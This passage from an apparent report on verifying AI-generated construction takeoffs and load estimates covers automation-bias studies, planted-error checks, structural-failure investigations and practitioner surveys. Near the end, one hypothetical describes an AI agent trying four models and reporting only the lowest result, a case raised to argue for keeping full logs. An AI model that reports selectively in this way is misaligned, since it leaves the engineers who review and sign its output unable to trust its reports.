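Only explaining the bias to students made a significant difference. It reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, but they still followed more than two of the six. An order to check, the word "Verify" and the presence of a second person had no significant effect. Nothing reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid had stayed silent. Skitka's result is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training does not prevent the bias, but the experiment did not test whether the benefit lasted beyond that session.

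The finding about "must" is awkward for professional bodies, since their texts consist mostly of instructions to verify AI output. A licensing board can punish an engineer who ignores the instruction, which the experimenters could not do. But a "check before use" label on an AI takeoff closely resembles the "Verify" prompt, and there is little reason to expect it to work better.

The result for pairs is less discouraging than it looks, because the experiment did not test a second person who measures the rooms without having seen the first set of figures. Both students saw the same screen and announcements, and the second student had 75 multiplication problems to do as well as helping to watch the gauges, so the setup resembled a colleague glancing over a takeoff between other jobs.

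### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If an AI's figure pulls the checker's own towards it, the obvious remedy is for the checker to write down an answer first. The studies above differ in whether people did this:

| Who checked | Own answer first? | Wrong AI output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a flight aid (Skitka) | No | 65% |
| Crowdworkers, rule errors (Beck and colleagues) | No | 69% |
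| Crowdworkers, wrong digits (Beck and colleagues) | No | 18% |
| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | 18% |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | 8% |

People who answered first generally accepted wrong output less often, but this comparison is weak evidence because the tasks were so different. The crowdworkers did as well on wrong digits as the public did on aircraft. The pathologists had also answered first, but two weeks earlier, so they were unlikely to remember their answers. Kahn and colleagues reminded people of their first answer just before asking whether they wanted to change it, which probably made it easier for them to keep that answer.

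To test the remedy properly, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to answer first and others to see the AI's answer straight away. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI systems, had all its participants say which of two answers they leaned towards before they saw the AI's choice and researched the question themselves. It compared participants who also received guidelines for checking the AI's answer with those who didn't, so it shows whether the guidelines help, but not whether giving a first impression does.

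There is still a strong case for answering first in estimating, because it turns a review into an independent check. A surveyor who measures five rooms before opening the AI takeoff can't be anchored by it. This takes as long as measuring those rooms without AI, so it is practical only for a sample or for the lines that matter most. The surveyor also has to keep the first measurement on record, because it is otherwise easy to adjust after seeing the software's figure.

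### Planting errors

Airport security systems sometimes insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find. A firm could do the same by changing a few quantities in an AI-generated takeoff before the reviewer sees it.

There is little evidence that planting errors makes reviewers more alert. Beck and colleagues came close to testing this by making the first three AI answers either all right or all wrong, which had no effect on how well people judged the next seven. But nobody told the participants when those three answers were wrong, so anyone who missed the errors could not learn from them. A planted error would probably work better if the reviewer found out about it immediately.

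In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

People responded only weakly to the failures. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, using it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Bids fell by only six cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in the fair price. The comparison is rough because success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use an AI tool and did not ask anyone to find its errors, so planted errors could lower a reviewer's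 trust without improving their checking.

A more dependable use of planted errors is to measure the detection rate, which every sampling calculation requires and few firms know. If a firm plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 14, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. To narrow the interval to about ten points either way, a firm would need around 80 planted errors, which it could plant over several months. These should include wrong room uses and wrong scales as well as mistyped quantities, because people performed very differently on each type in the emissions experiment. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the estimate goes out.

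### Explanations and confidence flags

Software can also explain its answers to help the checker. Ziadeh and Knoche found little agreement among studies about whether this works. In some studies, people spent more time considering a recommendation when they were shown evidence against it, while in others the evidence only added to their mental effort. Information about a model's training and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others. They think part of the disagreement comes from differences in who took part. Domain experts can often judge a case from the raw data, so they get less from an explanation of a single answer and more from knowing how the system works in general.

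For a takeoff, the most useful explanation is probably one the reviewer can check against another source. For example, "Live load 50 psf, because the architect's plan labels this room as an office" gives an engineer a fact to look up. A paragraph of fluent reasoning about office loading would take longer to read and be harder to test.

Some tools attach a confidence level to each answer, and people may respond to it whether or not it reflects accuracy. In the West Point study, some advice came with a statement that its source had been extensively tested, and some with a statement that testing was still under way. The researchers chose at random which advice was right, so the label carried no information about accuracy. But the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the better-tested label and 4.6% with the other. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust.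 Following a tested system more readily is sensible when the label is honest, but the same habit would mislead an engineer when it is not.

A stronger version of the confidence flag is an AI that withholds its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only some of them. According to the paper's full title, withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has.

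The equivalent in a takeoff is a program that leaves the quantities for awkward façades blank. This avoids misleading the estimator with a wrong number, but the estimator might not notice the gap, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. Software that withholds a quantity should therefore still list the item and block export of the takeoff until somebody has measured it.

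## How engineering checks have worked and failed

Engineers checked each other's calculations long before generative AI, and when a structure fails, investigators reconstruct who signed what and who reviewed it. Unlike the laboratory experiments, their reports cover working professionals whose signatures put their licences and other people's lives at stake. In three well-documented failures, engineers had approved the design, but the checks missed the part that broke.

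### Three grades of check

The cheapest check is a self-check, in which designers review their own work. A check by a colleague costs more, and one by a separate organisation costs the most, so many systems reserve outside checks for structures whose failure would do the most harm.

In the UK, designers of road structures submit design and check certificates. Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates* traces the practice to the 1970s, after several bridges around the world failed. The February 2025 version of Standards for Highways' *CG 300*, since superseded, sorts structures into four categories by consequences of failure, design complexity and whole-life cost. The designer proposes a category, and a technical approval authority has to agree to it.

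The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, suggests a similar scale with three design supervision levels (DSL) in an advisory annex.

| Who checks | UK highway category | Eurocode level |
|---|---|---|
| The designer alone | None | DSL1 |
| Another engineer, who may be on the design team | 0 and 1 | DSL2 |
| A separate team, which may be in the same organisation | 2 | DSL2 |
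| A separate organisation | 3 | DSL3 |

The UK standard also requires checkers to build their own analytical models and forbids them from exchanging calculation sheets with the designer, although the two may compare results as they go. These rules make the check fully independent, and they are much more precise than the phrase "independent checks" in the NCEES statement on AI.

An input error can still get through. Before the detailed design, the designer writes the agreed criteria in a document called an approval in principle, and the checker works from the same document. If that document gives the wrong load, both teams can calculate correctly and agree on a wrong answer. Checkers must report anything in the document that they think needs changing, but the error will be found this way only if someone questions a figure that the designer and the authority have already signed. The authority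 doesn't review the calculations.

Germany deals with a different weakness, the checker's dependence on the designer. For more demanding buildings, a state-recognised checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) examines the structural calculations and drawings. Arrangements vary between German states, but the building authority often appoints the checker and an official scale usually sets the fee, so a designer has little opportunity to shop around for a cheap or lenient review.

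A certificate can also record what a check covered. The *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a template from the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers, has separate lines for the data, methods, results and outputs. The checker confirms that the data is "accurate, complete, and appropriate". An engineer who signed the data line for the office lobby would vouch for the live load as well as the arithmetic.

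### How many errors a check finds

Few studies have measured how well these checks work. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, compared self-checking, independent detailed checking and overview checking, in which an experienced engineer looks for large errors without redoing the design. They reassessed undergraduate engineering students' exam answers to study self-checking, and surveyed practising engineers to study the other two. They then fitted mathematical models of how the size of an error, the time available and the checker's experience affect the result of a check.

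*Checking Models in Structural Design* describes its survey data as limited and its results as preliminary. The self-checking data are the hardest to apply to practice because they come from students in exams, who have a fixed time limit and can't return to the architect's plan later. The study supports including these factors in a model of checking more strongly than it supports any particular detection rate in a design office.

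The clearest figures come from *Error Control in Member Design*, which simulated the design of a steel rafter for a portal frame, the type of frame common in warehouses. It found that checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most, and that two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures from human error. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check removes, two checks at 0.6 would reduce 100 errors to 40 and then 16, while two at 0.9 would reduce them to 10 and then 1.

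Those calculations assume that the two checkers miss errors independently, and the simulation covers only a single rafter. A bridge has many more connections and construction stages, and a checker can fail to check a whole group of them.

*Optimization of Structural Design Checking* used the same kind of rafter to examine how much checking is worth paying for. It found that thorough self-checking plus an overview check was best, unless failure would be catastrophic, in which case one independent check was worth adding. This supports the graded systems, which put the most expensive check where an error would do the most damage. An independent check doesn't help if it is recorded but not carried out, as was partly the case in Florida.

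### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. The fourth-floor walkway hung from the ceiling on steel rods, with the second-floor walkway directly below it.

In the original design, each rod ran in one piece from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beam to the second floor. Each beam rested on its own nut, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel fabricator proposed two shorter rods instead, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the second floor. The nut under the fourth-floor beam then carried both walkways. If each walkway put a load *P* on its connection, the change doubled the load on that nut to 2*P*.

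The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load cut that to roughly 30%.

The engineer of record had sealed the structural drawings. His firm received the fabricator's shop drawings, which showed the two-rod arrangement. A technician reviewed them, and the firm returned them with its review stamp. Nobody at the firm calculated whether the new connection could carry the load. The calculation takes a few minutes and would have exposed the error, because the first step is to work out what hangs from the nut.

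The engineers had another opportunity to check the walkway connections after part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction in 1979. They undertook to check the atrium's steelwork but did not check those connections.

The engineers later argued that fabricators customarily designed steel connections. Missouri's authorities rejected that defence, found gross negligence, and revoked the licences of the engineer of record and the project engineer. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. The case established that engineers remain responsible for the work they seal, even when they delegate it. But both engineers already had that responsibility before the collapse, and neither of them did the calculation.

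The change also came after the main design was finished. The UK highway standard tries to address this problem by requiring a new agreement whenever an amendment affects the structure. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's beam sizes, then lets it revise the connections to suit a supplier, needs a similar rule.

### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a concrete base made of tall, hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger as a test when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank. Everyone on board escaped. The total economic loss was estimated at around $700 million.

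The failed wall bordered a tricell, the roughly triangular space between three neighbouring cells. Sea water filled the tricells and pressed on their walls. The designers had calculated the forces with the finite element method, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and solves equations for them. The pieces at the tricells were too large and badly shaped, so the program understated the shear forces there by 47%. The designers then put in too little reinforcement, and some of the steel bars were too short to anchor properly.

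SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, investigated the loss. A later, more careful analysis predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of 65 metres.

Repeating the computer run would have given the same wrong answer. A hand calculation would not, because it doesn't depend on how the program divides up the wall. At 65 metres, sea water exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. Take a strip of wall one metre high that spans 4 metres between its supports, a round figure for illustration. Each support has to carry half the load:

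650 × 4 / 2 = 1,300 kilonewtons.

A program that understated this by 47% would report about 690. The hand calculation is too crude for detailing the reinforcement, but it is easily accurate enough to show that one of the two numbers is badly wrong.

Norway had no equivalent of the American engineer's seal on this work. The design went through the companies' own quality procedures, and the consequences appear to have been mainly commercial, with no engineer losing a licence. The contractor had already built a series of similar platforms successfully. That record was evidence of competence, but it may also have made a familiar type of analysis seem to need less checking. Firms could likewise relax their checks on an AI tool that has performed well on fifty ordinary buildings.

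### The Florida International University bridge

The best-documented of the three failures is the collapse of a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami on 15 March 2018. The 174-foot concrete span fell onto a road that was open to traffic, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the bridge for the contractor MCM. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, published the details in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

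The span was a truss, with diagonal and vertical members joining the deck to a concrete canopy above. It failed where the northernmost diagonal, member 11, met the deck. This diagonal pushed down on the deck and outwards, towards the end of the bridge. Workers had cast the deck before the diagonal, so the outward push acted along a joint between old and new concrete.

FIGG made errors on both sides of the calculation, one of which was underestimating the force on the joint. It had four computer models of the bridge at different stages. One gave an outward force of about 2,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), but the two that FIGG used for the design gave less than 1,000. After the collapse, four Federal Highway Administration engineers each modeled the bridge with different software and got results from 1,806 to 1,846 kips, which meant FIGG's design figure was about 46% too low. The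 NTSB could not determine why FIGG had ignored its own higher result.

The other error concerned the joint's strength. With the values FIGG chose, the bridge code's formula reduces to

strength = 0.9 × (60 × steel area + clamping force),

with the steel area in square inches and the forces in kips. The clamping force comes from the weight pressing the two surfaces together. Engineers normally multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 to be cautious. Here the weight helps to hold the joint, so multiplying it by 1.25 makes the joint look stronger than it is. The Federal Highway Administration recommends 0.9 in this case, though the code didn't explicitly require it for this calculation. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there.

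A rough version of the correct calculation fits on half a page. Take the outward force as 1,835 kips and treat all of it as the effect of the bridge's own weight. Without the 1.25 factor it is 1,468. Member 11 sloped at about 32 degrees, so the downward force was tan 32° ≈ 0.62 times the outward force, or about 920 kips. FIGG provided 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, which gives

0.9 × (60 × 4.8 + 920) ≈ 1,090 kips.

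The rough calculation gives the joint about 60% of the strength it needed. According to the NTSB, the design should have had another 13 square inches of steel. Including that steel in the calculation raises the strength to about 1,790 kips, close to the required 1,835.

### The review that left out the joints

Florida's transport department required an independent peer review for a bridge this unusual. Its manual called for a thorough verification using different programs and processes, not just a check of the designer's plans and calculations. As written, this requirement was as demanding as the UK's category 3.

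FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had not budgeted for an outside firm. When the department insisted on one in June 2016, FIGG asked for bids. The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its fee to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, without changing the agreed scope.

Its engineer built a separate model in different software, as the manual required. But the model covered only the finished bridge, although the contract scope also required the construction stages. The engineer also did not check the joints between the truss members and the deck. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing them, but that the budget and time for it had not been agreed with FIGG.

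Louis Berger nevertheless submitted signed and sealed letters certifying that it had independently reviewed the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. A reader could not tell from the letters that the review had left out the joints. The firm also lacked the state qualification for complex concrete bridges. The department had rejected its application in 2013 but, because of a processing error, listed the firm as qualified on its website. Neither FIGG nor the department checked further.

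The NTSB named FIGG's load and capacity errors as the probable cause and the inadequate review as a contributing factor. It concluded that the collapse might have been prevented if the manual had explicitly required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint, and recommended adding that requirement.

The reviewer already knew that the joints should be analyzed but certified the plans without that analysis. Money and time seem to have mattered more than any gap in the rules, though a more explicit manual would help. The omission would have been much harder to hide if the certificate had to list each joint and construction stage, with the force the reviewer calculated for it. For AI-generated estimates, too, a list of the live loads the engineer looked up is far more informative than "verified by an engineer."

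Equipment World's *NTSB* reports a view that disputes the finding on the cause. Based on tests by the engineering firm WJE, it holds that the collapse happened because the builders had not roughened the old concrete before casting the new. The surface was smooth, although FIGG's calculation had assumed a roughness of a quarter of an inch. The state's general specifications called for roughening such joints, which supports the criticism of the builders. But FIGG's drawings specified the quarter-inch roughness elsewhere and omitted it at these joints. Whichever explanation deserves more weight, a reviewer who compared the calculation with the drawings could have noticed the mismatch.

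### Cracks and a repair without a review

The bridge also showed warning signs. A loud crack sounded on 24 February, when workers removed the temporary supports and the span carried its own weight for the first time. After workers placed the span over the road on 10 March and released the tension in member 11's steel rods, the cracks in the concrete grew quickly. Some were more than 40 times as wide as the 0.016-inch limit that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

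FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. Its engineer of record later said that this would return the bridge to an earlier condition and so was not a design change, which would have needed an independent review. The company inspecting the construction later said that someone at the meeting that day had asked for a review. The crew retightened the rods without one, and the bridge fell just after they finished.

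A reviewer could have seen the problem from the slope of the diagonal. Tightening the rods increased the clamping force, but it increased the outward push on the already failing joint by about 1.6 times as much. The tension FIGG had originally specified was also for an undamaged joint. Checking this independently would have taken much less work than reviewing the whole design, and by then it would probably have been more useful.

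The Federal Highway Administration suspended FIGG and its engineer in charge of the bridge from federally funded work and proposed to bar them, according to ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*. In 2021 the agency barred the firm until 2029. WFSU (2024) reports that the agency later proposed to extend the ban to affiliated companies, and that nine of them and their owner, Linda Figg, sued to stop it.

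### What collapses can't measure

These investigations show how checks fail, but not how often. When a reviewer finds a weak joint, the designer adds steel and there is no collapse to investigate. Many of the errors that reviewers miss don't cause a collapse either, because safety margins keep the structure standing. The public might therefore know about the same few disasters whether reviewers had caught 500 of 1,000 serious errors or 990.

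Collapses are also an unrepresentative sample of errors. All three structures depended heavily on a connection or wall with too little reserve strength, and the Florida bridge had only a single line of truss members, with no other path for the load. A similar error in a building with many columns might cause sagging or no visible damage. It is reasonable to check connections first when a failure there would bring down everything else, but these cases do not show that most design errors occur at connections.

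Hindsight makes the missing check look more obvious than it was. Investigators know which joint failed, but a reviewer with seven weeks has to choose which of many joints to check. This hardly excuses the omission at the Hyatt, because the calculation was simple. Sleipner's designers deserve more allowance for hindsight, since they had to notice that a sophisticated program had gone wrong in one small region of a very large model.

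### The cost of ordinary errors

Most construction errors lead to extra work rather than disaster. The Get It Right Initiative (GIRI), a non-profit group of clients, contractors and professional bodies, estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025) that avoidable errors in UK construction cost £10–25 billion a year. The range is wide, so it gives only a rough idea of the cost.

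GIRI defines an error as any action or inaction that leads to rework, extra work or a defect. This covers badly laid floors and instructions that never reached the site as well as wrong beam calculations. The root causes it lists include inadequate planning, late design changes, poor supervision and defective materials. Better checking of takeoffs and load estimates could save only part of the total cost of error, and the estimate of that cost doesn't show how large that part is.

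### AI errors in signed documents

No investigation comparable to the FIU report has traced an error from an AI tool's output through the engineer's review to a sealed document, and NSPE's Case 24-2 is fictional.

GIRI also uses hypothetical examples. In one, an AI system recommends going ahead with a concrete pour because the earlier tasks appear complete. A planner reads the system's reasoning, sees that it relied on a mislabelled status update, and finds that nobody has signed off the inspection of the reinforcing steel. In another, an AI system schedules partition walls too early, and a planner notices that the ceiling services have to go in first.

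In both stories, a person catches the error using information the system didn't have. But GIRI wrote these examples to show its recommended safeguards working, so they aren't evidence of how often planners would catch such errors.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that AI errors are rare. A contractor who finds an error before bidding corrects it, and a contractor who finds it later may absorb the loss. Even after a failure, investigators might not know whether a wrong live load came from a person or a program unless the firm had kept the inputs and outputs. At FIU, investigators could compare the results of FIGG's four models because the firm's calculations survived. If an AI agent had tried four models and reported only the lowest result, investigators would have needed its full log to discover the other three.

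## What practitioners report and what checking costs

Investigators have not yet traced an AI error through a signed estimate, so most of what we know about everyday checking comes from the people who do it. Estimators say an AI takeoff saves them nothing if they have to measure everything again before they trust it. In surveys, most engineers and contractors say they verify AI output, but they can mean very different things by "verify".

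### The verification paradox

For *AI integration in construction cost estimation*, Chau, Wang and Seni (2026) interviewed 12 professional estimators from eight US cost consultancies and general contractors, then a senior technology executive to corroborate the estimators' accounts. They describe a "verification paradox" in which estimators redo the takeoff by hand to check the AI's quantities, which cancels out the time the software saved.

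Redoing everything makes sense for an estimator who can't tell which lines are wrong. Two of the six priorities that Chau and colleagues drew from the interviews are directly relevant here. One is for tools to show how reliable each quantity is, so that the estimator can remeasure only the doubtful ones. That would help only if the reliability ratings were accurate, and the confidence scores in Ahuja's tests were only modestly better than chance. The other is better coverage of mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, because estimators still have to measure whatever the software can't. If a tool handles six hours of a ten-hour job and halves the time for that part, the estimator saves three hours.

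Twelve interviews are enough to establish that a practice exists, but not to show how common it is. If a fifth of all estimators redid every AI takeoff, a random group of 12 would include at least one of them 93% of the time. But if five of 12 randomly chosen estimators did it, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

### When AI saves time

AI saves time on a takeoff only if

*R* + *C* + *F* < *M*,

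where *R* is the time to run the software, *C* the time to check its output, *F* the time to fix the errors, and *M* the time to do the job by hand. If a colleague normally reviews manual takeoffs, that review belongs in *M*. Otherwise the comparison charges the AI for a check that the manual work needs too.

Suppose a 500-line takeoff takes ten hours by hand, or 1.2 minutes a line. These hours are invented for illustration. Under the risk-based sampling plan set out earlier for a takeoff of this size, the checker remeasures 170 lines, which takes 3.4 hours. Comparing one dimension on each of 20 sheets and finding 59 objects in the takeoff adds about 50 minutes.

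| Approach | Run | Check | Correct | Total hours | Compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11.5 | 1.5 hours longer |
| Risk-based check | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 hours shorter |
| Light review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 hours shorter |

The 5.5 hours for the risk-based check assume that the takeoff passes first time. Under the plan, isolated errors in the sample lead to more checking. Allowing for that, and assuming again a 70% detection rate, the average time depends heavily on how accurate the tool is:

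| Share of ordinary lines that are wrong | Average total hours |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.3 |
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 2% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 11.8 |

On these figures, the risk-based check stops saving time once a little over 2% of the ordinary lines are wrong. The general-purpose models in Handoff's test had error rates far above that, so an estimator using one would almost always end up measuring everything. The estimators who redo their takeoffs may be right not to trust their tools.

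Full repetition can still be useful when a firm wants two independent takeoffs of an important job. The firm gets both in 11.5 hours instead of about 20, and they are independent as long as the estimator measures before looking at the software's figures.

Light review takes four hours less than the risk-based check, even when the takeoff passes first time, which saves $320 at an assumed $80 an hour. The wrong-scale error in the carpet line described earlier left the bid about $21,200 short. Light review therefore costs more than it saves, on average, if it raises the chance of missing one such error by more than about 1.5 percentage points. For a line that feeds a load calculation, the possible loss is so much larger that four hours of an estimator's time hardly matters.

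Firms also have to pay for the software. A contractor's technology chief told Construction Dive that the cost of AI was becoming more tangible as its use spread through the organisation. If labour costs $80 an hour, a $40 charge for running a takeoff offsets the saving from half an hour of work.

### The classroom saving

The 51% time saving mentioned at the start comes from *Integrating AI in Construction Estimation Education* (Zhao, Lin and Na, 2025), in which 60 undergraduates estimated the flooring areas of a school building with Togal AI and with Bluebeam Revu 20, a conventional measuring program. With Togal, the students finished 51.3% faster and measured 20.4% more accurately. They handled a change order, a revision to the job after the first estimate, 75.7% faster.

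This figure probably doesn't include the kind of checking a professional would do. *AI in Construction Classrooms* (Lin, 2025) lists the steps of the exercise as interpreting the plan, dividing up roles, measuring four types of flooring, adding up the areas and handling the change order, with no separate step for checking. A few students said the AI was so fast that they had stopped double-checking, so some of the time they saved may be time they would otherwise have spent checking.

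If the same percentage applied to the ten-hour job, the AI takeoff would take 4.9 hours. The estimator would still finish sooner than by hand if extra checks took less than 5.1 hours. The 4.2-hour risk-based check is short enough if the takeoff passes, but repeating the takeoff in full is not.

The students were more accurate with Togal even though some of them checked less. But beginners are slow and make many mistakes when they measure by hand, so the software looks better than it would beside an experienced estimator. Measuring flooring in a school also favours the software, since most of the boundaries are walls.

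A faster takeoff doesn't shorten the whole estimate by the same proportion. *Construction Cost Estimation* (2025), which draws on ten interviews with industry experts about their current work, describes time lost to inconsistent quantity formats, scattered historical data and manual reviews of subcontractors' prices. A takeoff program doesn't remove any of these problems.

### What 21 interviewees told ACEC

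Nearly all of the 21 people interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute acknowledged that AI makes technical mistakes, but very few saw this as the profession's greatest concern. They were more concerned about whether firms review the work properly. Engineering leaders said AI deserves the same scepticism as structural or hydraulic software. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a conventional solver gives the same answer each time it runs the same file, while a language model may use a different live load on its second attempt.

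Technology vendors and consultants blamed many errors on missing project information rather than on the models. They have a commercial reason to say so, but their claim is consistent with the test results in which most of the remaining mistakes were input errors. Public infrastructure owners cared little whether engineers used AI, as long as the answer was right.

On liability, participants generally advised engineers to record their judgement, including which AI assumptions they accepted or rejected and why, rather than every exchange with the software. That record would help an engineer defend a decision in court, but an investigator tracing the source of a wrong live load would also need the software's inputs and outputs. A couple of participants had seen owners add AI clauses to engineering contracts, covering matters such as disclosure, approval and acceptable use.

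Several interviewees thought firms underestimate how much their staff use AI without telling anyone, and firms can't plan checks for tools they don't know about. Individual engineers can now build their own tools and agents, but many firms have little experience of testing and maintaining such software.

Checking also has to be paid for, and many firms charge by the hour or set fees based on expected hours. Paul Beeston of the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall told RICS that AI may end this model. If clients expect fees to fall as fast as the time spent measuring, firms will be tempted to cut checking too. Pressures of money and time had a similar effect on the review of the Florida bridge.

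The institute emphasises how strongly its six groups of participants agreed, but says it did not set out to measure how common their views are. It deliberately chose people with experience of AI, and its 21 interviews average only three or four per group. It also based the interviews on a list of risks it had already drawn from published literature, so it is less surprising that participants recognised those risks. The institute discloses that AI tools helped with the analysis. Even if 21 randomly chosen engineers had all agreed, that would show only that more than about 87% of the profession agreed, and these 21 were not chosen at random and were not all engineers.

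### How many people use AI

The best current adoption figure from a professional body comes from a RICS survey from the first quarter of 2026. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of 1,883 construction respondents worldwide used AI at work at least somewhat, up from a little over half the year before. Most of this use was tentative, with about 39% of respondents describing early pilots, 19% regular use in specific processes, and about 4% widespread or full use.

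Other surveys give very different totals. ASCE (2025) reported a survey by the software company Bluebeam, and Deloitte's *Engineering and construction industry outlook* reported one by the software company Sage and the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC). Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) surveyed individuals, including students.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
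|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues | 1,883 construction respondents | AI in some part of their work | About two-thirds |
| Bluebeam | 1,000 design and construction professionals | AI in operations | 27% |
| Sage and AGC | US contractors | Using AI or planning to invest more | 61% |
| Omni Calculator | 403 US engineers and students | AI in work or studies | 86% |

Some of these surveys would count an engineer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email as an AI user. The figure closest to AI takeoffs is the 23% that Sage and AGC found for estimating.

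Storey and colleagues also asked how far organisations followed the RICS standard on AI. Only 14% of construction respondents reported strong or full alignment, and 26% had not heard of the standard, so their organisations are unlikely to be taking dip samples because of it. RICS doesn't regulate everyone who answered, and the standard took effect only in March, during the survey quarter.

### What people mean by verifying

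Omni Calculator reports that 89% of engineers who use AI "verify every result", but according to R&D World, they said only that they trust AI results with verification and not without it. Someone can hold that attitude and still skip the check on a busy day. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of general users, found that 38% always verified, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

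The errors engineers catch also depend on how they check. As their default check, 52.4% of the engineers did a quick calculation by hand and 29.4% consulted a manual or textbook. A quick calculation would catch a floor area four times too large, but for the lobby it would only confirm the arithmetic. Looking up the code would reveal that the lobby's live load was wrong, unless the AI had labelled the room an office and the engineer had accepted the label.

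For *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0*, Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues gave three scenarios to 33 US construction professionals in the summer of 2025. When a digital cost estimate conflicted with a human one, 68% chose to verify and 32% chose to accept the result. The paper says that only 3% accepted automated output without review, but in its table that figure applies only to the scheduling scenario, and the figure for safety planning is 35%.

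Farooqui and colleagues conclude that people with a stronger sense of accountability verify more, but their evidence is weak. They tested 12 correlations and only one was significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance nearly half the time. The questions were also about how early-career employees behave, not how accountable the respondents felt. The paper describes the scoring in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether a high score means more accountability or less.

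Farooqui, Hassan and Khalid (2026), in *Digital Technologies in Construction Curriculum*, surveyed 102 construction students. Most favoured checking digital output, but support was weaker when a scenario involved time pressure or a formal hierarchy. The students were answering a questionnaire, and a real bid deadline could have a larger effect.

### Errors that nobody can report

Estimators can report the errors they found but not the ones they missed. Suppose two reviewers check different takeoffs and each finds 14 errors. If the first takeoff had 15 errors and the second had 40, the first reviewer missed one and the second missed 26, but both would honestly give the same answer in a survey. Distinguishing between the two reviewers requires planted errors or a second set of measurements.

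Professionals also have a reason to overstate their checking, since a chartered surveyor who admits to relying on unchecked AI may be admitting to a breach of the rules. Trust ratings don't solve this problem. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 63 people gave an average rating of 3.02 out of 5 when asked how far they trusted an AI system's literature summaries without additional checking. The researchers rightly did not treat this as evidence that anyone would skip the check.

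*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study that observed 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. The analysts started by looking at what the tool had done. When something looked wrong, they turned to whether the results made sense. An office live load in a lobby doesn't look wrong, so it might never prompt the second check. The review also cites research showing that people rely on AI more when its output takes more effort to check. People may therefore drop the slowest checks first, such as going back to the plans for each room's use.

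### Training the next checkers

The break-even condition counts only the hours spent on the current job, so it leaves out the small gain in skill a trainee gets from doing a takeoff by hand. The ACEC interviewees said that young engineers had traditionally built their judgement by doing repetitive calculations, checking drawings and researching standards, and several asked where that experience would come from if AI did the work. One public owner thought that losing the ability to spot AI errors was a greater long-term risk than the errors themselves.

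Surveyors have similar worries. One respondent to the RICS survey wrote that newly qualified colleagues were already using AI and "blindly trusting it", and another feared for firms' ability to develop graduates. Nearly every engineering firm will need people who can sign, since 96% have positions that require a professional engineer's licence, according to ACEC's *Engineering Firms Remain Resilient Amid Growing Economic Uncertainty* (2026).

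This fear is plausible but so far untested. None of these interviews or surveys followed trainees to see how well they later caught errors. Routine work may also not be the best way to learn. A junior who measures 400 similar rooms probably learns less from the last 300 than from the first 100.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that universities teach manual estimating first, then introduce AI and have students explain why the two results differ. At Auburn University, students do takeoffs by hand and compare them with Togal's.

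A firm could do the same with the risk-based check by having a trainee measure the 170 chosen lines before opening the AI takeoff, then go through the differences with a senior colleague. If the trainee took twice as long as an experienced estimator, the job would take 8.9 hours instead of 5.5, plus the senior colleague's time. This would use up most of the time saved, but the firm would get an independent check and the trainee would learn to measure.

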